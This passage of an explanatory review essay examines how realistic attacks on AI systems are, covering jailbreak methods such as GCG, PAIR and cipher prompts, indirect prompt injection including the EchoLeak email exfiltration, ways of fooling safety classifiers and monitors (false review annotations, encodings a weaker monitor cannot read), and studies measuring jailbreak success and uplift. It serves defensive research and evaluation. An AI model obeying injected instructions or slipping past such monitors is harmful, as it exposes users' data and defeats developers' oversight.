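Each attack was possible against at least one system, but the white-box evasion that so many papers studied was possible against only about one in 25. Evasion without seeing the model was possible more than eight times as often. These are shares of all 271 respondents, 70 of whom left some questions blank, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Grosse and colleagues also point out that if a company collects its data from public websites, attackers can poison it without access to the company's own copy.

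They also found a mismatch between the number of queries attacks need and the number respondents allowed. Of 11 black-box evasion methods in an earlier review, 8 needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The 4.8% figure overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. In total, about 29% of respondents allowed 100 queries or more.

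The survey measures whether attackers have an opportunity, not whether they use it. It relies on what practitioners know about their own systems, and most of them worked in Europe or North America. In a talk on the study, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse (2024) listed reasons practitioners had given in an earlier survey for calling evasion irrelevant. They controlled access to their data, evasion didn't matter for their use, or they doubted that an attacker posed a threat. The new figures support the point about access for many companies, but not for the roughly one third whose systems accept inputs from strangers.

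### When a robust model is worth its price

Even a company that strangers can attack may do better without a robust model, meaning one trained to resist adversarial examples. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, argue that this is true of most applications. Robust models cost more to train, by their estimate easily 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Leaving out the training cost, they find the point at which the two models do equal damage:

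$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The ordinary model has accuracy $A$, the robust model has accuracy $A-z$, and a share $p$ of inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake causes a loss of $c_n$, and a successful attack causes a loss of $c_a$. The ordinary model, on the left, fails on every attack, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If both kinds of mistake cause the same loss, the equation reduces to $z = pA$. When the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate, which is less than one percentage point below the ordinary model.

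The answer changes quickly with the costs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same equation allows the robust model to lose nearly 9 points of accuracy, and at a hundred times it allows nearly 48. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster gets a loan approved and moves the money abroad. Their advice for most companies therefore depends on attacks being rare and on cheaper protection being available elsewhere in the system. They argue for both but have not counted how many companies are in that position. The equation also treats $p$ as fixed, but an attacker who finds a working trick will probably reuse it and may sell it, which was Goodfellow's point about repeatable errors.

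### Three reasons to study attacks

Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break many of the published defences, was dissatisfied with the field for reasons of his own. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he gave three reasons for studying attacks: to make models more reliable in general, to make them withstand the worst possible attack, and to make them withstand the attacks people actually carry out. A paper that serves one of these aims well can be nearly useless for another.

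Research on general reliability doesn't need to assume an attacker. A good paper in this area shows that a model makes fewer mistakes on the inputs it will receive in use, including kinds of distortion that its developers left out of training. A defence that resists invisible changes but classifies ordinary images less accurately fails this standard.

Worst-case research, by contrast, assumes the attacker knows everything, because it tests whether the defence has any weakness. A defence has to survive attacks designed specifically against it, and an attack paper succeeds if it refutes a claim that people believed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner met this standard without identifying any real attacker, so the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients would not count against their work. Progress on worst-case robustness has been slow, however. Carlini compared the field with cryptography,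 which after a similar number of years had a cipher that was "basically perfect", while robustness researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He did credit them with learning how to evaluate a defence properly.

If the aim is to stop practical attacks, a paper needs a system in use, an attacker who would plausibly want to defeat it, and the cost of the attack. By that standard, a clumsy trick that gets past Facebook's four layers of defence is worth more than an elegant one that works on benchmark pictures. A year earlier, Carlini's *Adversarial attacks that matter* had checked well-known attacks for new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. Early work typically had only the new ideas. He proposed content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as targets, partly because researchers would have to attack an unknown model with few queries. He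 wanted realism mainly because it exposes new problems, and he said he cared less about whether a defence was robust than about learning something from it.

Much of what Gilmer and colleagues objected to came from mixing these standards. A paper would open with a practical concern, such as attackers causing car crashes, and then report a worst-case score under rules that no real attacker has to follow. The result might be sound, but the paper gave the wrong reason for caring about it.

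### What carried over to language models

Jailbreak research took its methods almost directly from the earlier work on classifiers. GCG, a white-box search for strings that get a chat model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, applies the gradient technique to text instead of pixels. Jailbreak papers also report success rates on shared benchmarks, as the earlier papers did, and they face the same suspicion that real attackers use simpler methods.

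The limit on the size of the change did not carry over to jailbreak research. A chat user can type anything, so the main objection of Gilmer and colleagues doesn't apply to jailbreaks. But the limit also made results easy to score. A computer can check whether a classifier's label has changed from "cat" to "dog", but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer about explosives is really harmful.

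Access also differs. Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their figures are weak evidence about chat products. Nearly anyone can use a public chatbot and see at once whether it has refused, which gives attackers the feedback that Facebook's spammers lack. Anyone can get white-box access to a model whose weights are public. When a provider monitors use in ways users can't see and then closes an account, it restores some of the invisibility that Apruzzese and colleagues described.

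The break-even calculation is much harder to apply to jailbreaks than to spam, because a spammer succeeds once his message gets past the filter, while a jailbreaker gets only a text that may or may not be useful. The drawback of a stronger safeguard on a chat model is mostly the harmless requests it refuses, which developers can count. Attacks are probably a small share of requests. The harm from one successful attack, $c_a$, could range from nothing to a great many lives. Depending on the value chosen for $c_a$, a developer using the same equation could conclude either that the safeguard should be left out or that a large number of needless refusals is acceptable.

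## Attacks on models and attacks on deployed products

Jailbreak researchers usually test a model on its own, but a fraudster who wants fake bank letters has to get them from a product, where other software reads his prompts, checks the model's answers and records both. Some critics conclude that an attack is real only if it works on a product people use. This rule is good only if products reliably stop attacks that work on the model alone, and if a product that resists an attack today will still resist it next year.

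### The layers of a product

GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2026, is a well-documented example. Its system card, the developer's published report on testing, describes several checks on conversations about hacking, biology or chemistry. The model may refuse to answer. If it answers, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation involves one of these subjects. If so, a slower model compares the answer with a list of forbidden kinds of help and can block it. OpenAI may review accounts that trigger these checks too often, sometimes using a human reviewer, and can restrict or close them. Verified researchers can apply for some kinds of help that other users can't get.

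Other products have similar layers. The table shows how each layer tends to affect an attack found on an open model.

| Layer | What it does | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The product's own model | Refuses some requests | The attack has to work on a model with different training |
| Input classifier | Reads the request and can block it | The wording has to look harmless to a second reader, which the researcher never tried to fool |
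| Output classifier | Reads the answer and can block it | Disguising the request is not enough if the answer is plainly harmful |
| Rate limits | Cap the number of requests | A search that needs thousands of tries becomes slow or expensive |
| Account checks and bans | Link requests to a customer and can shut him out | Every failed try puts the account at risk |
| Logs | Keep a record for investigators | The developer can find a successful trick later and block it |
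| Tools and outside data | Let the model search, read files or take actions | The attack can do more damage, and the attacker has more ways in |

OpenAI measured how much its layers of safeguards reduced the success of one attack. It ran automated searches for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, using over 700,000 hours of chip time. With blocking switched off, as it would be in a paper that tested only the model, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak, close to the 83.6% it completed without one. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI added further defences, it completed none.

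Biology tests of the earlier GPT-5.5 had a similar result. Persistent expert testers could get the model to answer, but OpenAI reports that the classifier recognised the most serious jailbreaks and that the released version blocked all of those that testers had found and verified. Both accounts come from the company that sells the product and describe attacks it already knew about.

The outer layers also make mistakes, both missing harmful cases and flagging legitimate work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases. When OpenAI tested the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, on another difficult set, only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were actually harmful or high-risk.

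A classifier is also a model, so attackers can fool it too. Ivan Evtimov and colleagues expected this in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). Government testers later found they could bypass Anthropic's early classifiers entirely with certain false annotations, such as a claim that a person had reviewed the exchange. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it has since fixed the flaw.

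Sometimes an attack works on a deployed product even though it fails on an open model. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, raises one possibility in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). An attacker and a strong model could converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models often understand encodings that smaller ones don't. A researcher who tried such an attack on a small open model would probably think it useless.

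### Weaknesses outside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In its experience, attacks aimed only at a model may not work on the product that contains it, and testers who ignore the product's filters, databases and other ordinary software are likely to miss important flaws.

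In one operation, the team got an assistant to reveal some of its internal functions, used hidden instructions to make it write a script that ran those functions, and extracted private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. Testing the bare model with a list of forbidden questions would have found none of this, because no single answer in the chain had to be forbidden. The team recommends starting from the harm an attacker could do with a particular product and working backwards to the possible attacks.

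Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users, had a similar experience. They often found the flaw in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models received inputs outside the range they were built for, and an attacker could learn about the system from the odd results. Making each model more accurate did not remove these errors.

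They also found that the way an input reaches a model can make an attack much harder. An attacker who must put an object in front of a camera needs more skill, and often more money, than one who can send any image file to an online service. On video, the attack may also work in one frame and fail in the next. Evtimov and colleagues therefore judge a defence by its work factor, the amount of effort it requires from the attacker. By this measure, a filter can be worth having even if experts can beat it, provided that it requires far more effort from the attacker than from the defender.

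Most of this evidence is one company's account of its own systems. It still shows why an attack's success rate on a bare model is a poor estimate of the danger from the product, and that the estimate can be too high or too low.

### Prompt injection, 2023 to 2026

The doubts about prompt injection were resolved one at a time. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the attack, which they called indirect prompt injection. They tried it on small applications of their own and on Bing Chat, which Microsoft had just released. Bing Chat followed the instructions hidden in pages they had prepared.

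After that, nobody could reasonably doubt that the attack could affect a product in public use. But Bing Chat could do little at the time except search and talk, so an attacker could try to mislead users or coax information out of them, but could not get at their files. A sceptic could still argue that such an attack was hardly worth the trouble.

Companies then gave assistants access to people's mail and documents. In January 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrated their method with an attack on a mail assistant, much like the one Willison imagines. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a working attack of this type on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files.

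The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, Copilot could send private data to an outside address without anyone clicking anything. The attack had to get past a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injections, as well as restrictions on links and outside addresses.

EchoLeak removed any doubt that an attacker could gain something, since a company's internal documents are worth stealing, or that an attacker could get access, since anyone can send an email. It also showed that the attack could get through several of the layers in the table. There was still no known victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

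It was still unclear whether anyone outside research was planting such instructions. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed about 15,300 instructions to AI systems on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions came from a few templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

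The count shows that people do plant these instructions, but it only somewhat reduces the doubt about whether they have harmed anyone. An instruction on a page may never reach an assistant, or the assistant may ignore it. Khodayari and Acharya also include site owners among the people who write these instructions, and some owners may only want to stop AI software from using their pages. But the count can also miss harmful attacks, because a search of the public web can't find one like EchoLeak, which arrives in a private mailbox.

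Prompt injection became dangerous mainly because its targets changed, whereas MD5 became dangerous to use mainly because researchers improved the attack. The basic prompt injection technique of 2023 became useful to attackers once companies connected their models to something worth stealing.

### How long an expert needs

UK AISI measures a product's resistance by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it gets forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute has found one in every system it has tested.

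Its 2025 figures compare two leading systems, released six months apart and tested on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known trick worked on it. Jailbreaking the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new technique, about 40 times as much effort. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's system cards and concern hacking.

| System | Requests | Time UK AISI needed |
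|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Hacking | About 10 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The table doesn't establish a steady trend, because defences vary by subject and developer. Biology is among the best-defended subjects, partly because a developer can block many dangerous questions about it without inconveniencing many people. Hacking questions are harder to block, since people who defend computer networks ask much the same questions as people who attack them. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives jailbreak times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects on the same model.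 UK AISI's times also varied widely between developers.

More capable models aren't reliably safer either. UK AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship ($R^2 = 0.097$, where 1 would mean one score predicted the other perfectly). The developer's effort on safeguards seemed to matter far more.

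An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than these testers. During the GPT-5.6 tests, UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI switched off some of its safeguards and enforcement so that the testers could examine individual parts.

Other testers spent 1,375 hours on the monitor planned for GPT-5.3-Codex and found 6 complete universal jailbreaks, an average of one every 229 hours. The groups differed greatly in skill. The better ones were faster, and some of the weaker ones found nothing. The testers worked with earlier models, and OpenAI changed the monitor's settings during the campaign, so the average is only a rough estimate of how long it would take to jailbreak the finished product.

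The number of tries matters too. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex had a success rate of 77.8%, but this allowed up to 200 tries at each request. If every try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If the chance of success within $k = 200$ tries is $P = 0.778$, the chance per try, $p$, is about 0.75%. An attacker banned after 10 tries would then succeed only about 7% of the time. This estimate is too low, since some requests are easier than others and a banned user can open another account. But it shows why Evtimov and colleagues, who seldom succeeded on the first attempt even with complete knowledge of the system, recommend cutting people off after several bad inputs.

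In another respect, the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak make products look safer than they are, because once somebody has found one, a novice can copy it until the developer blocks it. Finding them may also stop depending on scarce experts. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

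Developers fix vulnerabilities that testers report. After government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's detectors, the company redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI had found in GPT-5.6, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Layered safeguards apparently delay attackers without stopping them. UK AISI thinks the delay can still be valuable because defenders can use it to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

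### Objections to counting only products

If only attacks on products counted, much of the evidence would be hard to check. Companies change their products without notice, and outsiders can't see which layer stopped an attack, so other researchers often can't repeat the test. Even UK AISI couldn't confirm that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, because the version it received had a configuration error. By September 2026 GPT-5.6 had a successor, GPT-6 Astra, so the figures for GPT-5.6 described an older product. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

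But some parts of a product change much more slowly. Evtimov and colleagues found that models were hard to replace when other software depended on the form of their outputs, and companies sometimes had to run old and new versions side by side. Flaws in the models could therefore last a long time. The researchers advised developers to leave the model alone and put defences around it, since these are quicker to update. A developer who follows that advice may block an attack within days without fixing the underlying weakness. A paper about the bare model is then useful for showing what happens if the outer defence fails, provided it doesn't claim to have broken the product.

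Open-weight models raise a different problem for the rule, because people use them too. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any added classifier. These models are also getting closer to the best closed ones. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

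This answers the complaint that nobody uses the target, but it makes the jailbreak less important. A criminal who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether, so he has little need for a clever prompt. The prompt matters more when a business runs an open model behind its website, because visitors can't alter the weights and the business may not have added any classifiers. A paper that tests an open model would be more convincing if it stated which of these two situations it addresses.

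The rule is least convincing when a product is about to gain new abilities. A weakness that produces only a silly answer this year may expose private data next year, once the developer has connected the model to a mailbox. Almost any flaw could become dangerous with the right tools, so a researcher who makes this argument should say which tools and why people are likely to add them. Greshake and colleagues did so in 2023, two years before EchoLeak, and one of their test applications was an assistant that could read and send email.

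## What a successful jailbreak gives an attacker

A jailbreak that gets past every layer of a product leaves the attacker with an answer, which may or may not be worth having. Suppose a fraudster who speaks no Danish wants letters that appear to come from a Danish bank. Three things have to happen before a jailbreak helps him:

- The model writes a letter instead of refusing.
- The letter is good, with fluent Danish and details that match what the bank really sends.
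- The letter gets money from people who would have thrown away the letters he already makes with free translation software.

A jailbroken model can stop refusing but write nonsense. It can also write an excellent scam letter that fools only the people the attacker's old letters would have fooled anyway. Researchers often report a single success rate after measuring only whether the model refused, and readers can easily assume that the rate also covers whether the output was good and whether it helped the attacker.

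### Replies with nothing in them

In 2023 Yong and colleagues attacked GPT-4 by translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic, and counted 43% of the attempts as successes. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. The original paper had printed the beginning of what looked like bomb instructions, but when Souly and colleagues read GPT-4's replies in full, they found no usable information about explosives.

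They blamed the scoring. Many researchers counted any reply as a success unless it was an explicit refusal. Souly and colleagues proposed a replacement, StrongREJECT, which has 313 forbidden requests with checkable answers and uses a language model as the judge:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with the judgments of paid human raters on 1,361 replies. Searching the replies for typical refusal phrases, a common method at the time, gave scores that were too high by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT's scores were too high by about 0.01.

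"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, scoring the replies from 0 to 1. Most jailbreaks scored below 0.2 on GPT-4o, and the scores were usually much lower than the original papers had claimed. But an attacker who tried every method and kept the best reply to each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models.

The scores were low partly because some jailbreaks made the answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. There were no refusals for a jailbreak to remove, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

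These models are now old, so the scores are out of date, but the method has a weakness that still matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which are to rate how convincing and specific a reply is and to choose the higher number when in doubt. A confident, detailed reply can therefore score well even if it is wrong. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) had already reported that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, in which the model made up the content.

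Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested whether automated judges notice when a jailbroken model's answer is false. They started with 50 answers based on real criminal knowledge, replaced the facts with made-up ones and kept the malicious tone. They tried five published judging methods, each with four models as the judge. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the judge still counted more than half of the false answers as successful jailbreaks. With the method from JailbreakBench, every model counted at least 98% of them as successful. The methods also disagreed with one another about the original answers.

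Yan and colleagues also measured how much the models knew about crime, without using any jailbreak. They wrote multiple-choice questions based on underground manuals on drugs, weapons and fraud, and asked each one three times with the options in a different order. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models chose the right answer all three times on 48–58% of the questions, and at least once on 82–84%. Yan and colleagues took the higher figure as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge.

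Much of that gap could be luck. With four options, three independent random guesses have a $1-(3/4)^3$ chance, about 58%, of including the right answer. A model that always answered 55% of the questions correctly and picked at random on the rest would be right at least once on about 81% of them, which is close to the reported result. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what a criminal would get. He would also have trouble using the answers, because a person who needs to ask usually can't tell which ones are wrong. This may be changing, since a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the stronger models tested, was right all three times on 67–70% of the questions.

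### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak damages an answer. Marking instructions for a weapon takes an expert, who would also need to see what the same model would have written if it had never learned to refuse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. These were school mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions, which a computer can mark.

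The researchers first recorded how many questions a model answered correctly. Then they made it refuse the same questions by giving it a standing instruction not to discuss the subject, fine-tuning it on examples of refusal, or rewording the mathematics to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the model's existing safety training. Because odd wording might itself cause mistakes, they also made a version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a bomb question only if the model could solve the unicorn version.

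Finally they applied a jailbreak and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the model had lost:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model gets right. JailUtil is the share that the jailbroken model gets right among those it answers. Because refusals don't count in JailUtil, an attack that rarely works can still have a low jailbreak tax.

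The tax varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school problems before it was jailbroken. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers, had a tax of up to 91% on those problems, which would leave the jailbroken model getting only about 8 in 100 right. The tax was almost zero for filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, and for fine-tuning the model to answer again. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so an attack's success rate can't be used to measure the quality of the answers.

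PAIR had been among the best attacks in Souly and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible if the damage depends on the task. Rewriting a request for a hateful leaflet may do little damage to the answer, whereas rewriting a mathematics problem can easily cause the model to get it wrong. (Nikolić and colleagues also ran a version of PAIR with instructions not to change the question itself.) The marking also differs, since a judge who rates how convincing an answer is may not notice a wrong number.

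### What happened with stronger models

In May 2026 Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the measurement on newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. Nineteen hid the request in some kind of cipher, and the others used methods such as role-play and false instructions. They tested all 28 on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions, mostly biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the one that worked best, as a determined attacker would.

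The table shows the percentage of questions that the weakest and strongest set-ups tested answered correctly without a jailbreak, and the average percentage with one. The strongest set-up was Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
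| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to weapons) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT, text only (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (planning work with DNA) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios, and it lost an average of about 3.5% on the other four sets. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that UK AISI announced in February, Opus lost only about 2%.

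The weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the ciphers. Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks that made the prompt much longer hurt performance more. Performance also seemed to drop more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact, though five sets of questions are too few to be sure.

An attacker cares more about how good the answers are than about how much accuracy the model has lost. On all five sets, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outperformed the previous year's Sonnet 4.5, which was not jailbroken. The loss in accuracy would have to be much larger to give a criminal a reason to prefer an old model that answered freely.

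Longer tasks may be different. Zhu and colleagues tried nine of the jailbreaks on a research agent that searched the web, delegated work to other agents and put together a final answer. The average score fell by 40%, a result they call preliminary. They tried only one way of adapting the jailbreaks to an agent, so an attacker who worked at it might lose less. An attacker might also lose more, because the agent kept slipping out of cipher into plain text, which a monitor on a real product would probably have noticed.

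These results mostly limit the earlier ones to weaker models and particular attacks rather than overturning them. The one direct conflict is over whether the tax is lower for more capable models. Nikolić and colleagues concluded that it isn't, because they found it about as high in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as in the 8-billion-parameter version. Zhu and colleagues found a large reduction across the Claude models. Both may be right about the models they tested, since the best Claude models are far more capable than any version of Llama 3.1.

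The largest accuracy losses of 2025 came from PAIR and similar attacks that use a second model to rewrite the prompt. Zhu and colleagues didn't test any of these attacks, so their new paper doesn't contradict those results, and it remains unclear how much accuracy a current model would lose. They also used the best of ten ways of asking, which may have made the losses they measured smaller than those a less careful attacker would see.

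The earlier papers no longer support the hope that a jailbreak will make a strong model's answers much worse. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of quality when arguing that a model is safe. They tested only one company's models, on harmless questions, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Still, Anthropic would presumably have preferred the opposite result, because worse answers from jailbroken models would have given its products some extra protection.

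### What the attacker could do already

Even a perfect answer gives the attacker little if he could easily have found it elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging models with public weights by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to that of existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

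1. State the threat model.
2. Work out the risk that exists without the open model.
3. Work out what defences exist already.
4. Give evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues examined earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was not enough to establish the marginal risk.

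The same reasoning works for a jailbreak. The capability gain is the difference it makes to the attacker's chance of success:

$$G = P(\text{success} \mid \text{existing tools and the jailbreak}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{existing tools})$$

The gain depends on the person as well as the prompt. A chemist may learn nothing from an answer that saves a beginner a month of reading, but the beginner may be unable to carry it out. (Anthropic's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks scores capability gain separately.)

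By this standard, StrongREJECT scores are weak evidence of danger, because Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. This made the answers easy to check and safe to publish. A jailbreak with a perfect score therefore saves its user about an hour per question. That could matter to a fraudster who needs thousands of different letters, but it hardly matters to somebody who wants one answer. A low score can still show that a jailbreak produces nothing useful.

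### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on capability gain in biology comes from a randomized trial in which people did real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

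Participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Only 4 of 77 participants with language models (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone. The models seemed to help somewhat with individual tasks. With them, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without them, a difference that just missed statistical significance ($P = 0.059$). Participants with models also got further through most of the procedures. But the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and both groups named YouTube as their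 most helpful resource.

The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% doesn't prove that the models were useless, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. When they pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have slightly reduced the novices' chances of success or improved them substantially, but a very large improvement looks unlikely for these novices and these models.

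*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions answered on a computer. Those with language models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On one set of long virology questions, the models made no clear difference. Together, the two studies suggest that a large gain in correct answers can lead to a much smaller gain in laboratory work.

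Hong and colleagues ran their trial on models with the safety classifiers switched off. They didn't test jailbreaks, but their participants were roughly in the position of an attacker whose jailbreak always works and doesn't make the model less accurate. A jailbreak can hardly give someone more than the same model would give with no safeguards. If novices gained only modestly from nearly unrestricted models in 2025, they would probably not have gained more by jailbreaking the restricted ones.

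That conclusion is about beginners working alone in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory, which made the tasks easier than in real life. But a real attacker might have training or years to practise, and newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

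### How the gain from one jailbreak can disappear

The capability gain from a jailbreak can change even when the jailbreak stays the same. The fraudster's Danish letters are an example, with invented numbers. In January, translation software gives him letters that persuade 2 in every 1,000 recipients to pay, and a jailbroken commercial assistant writes letters that persuade 10. By October, anyone can download a free model that writes equally good letters without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak no longer gives him any capability gain.

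| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests on which the jailbreak works | 80% | 80% |
| Victims per 1,000 letters without the jailbreak | 2 | 10 |
| Victims per 1,000 letters with the jailbreak | 10 | 10 |
| Capability gain, in victims per 1,000 letters | 8 | 0 |

If the company had blocked the jailbreak in January, it would have spared 8 people for every 1,000 letters, but blocking it in October spares nobody. A paper that described the jailbreak as dangerous in January and a reviewer who described it as harmless in October would both be right, even though the prompt and the success rate had not changed.

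A capability gain of zero in October means only that this jailbreak adds nothing to the danger. The people who receive the letters are no safer, and they are probably worse off because fraudsters who never learned the jailbreak can now write good Danish letters too.

### A baseline that keeps moving

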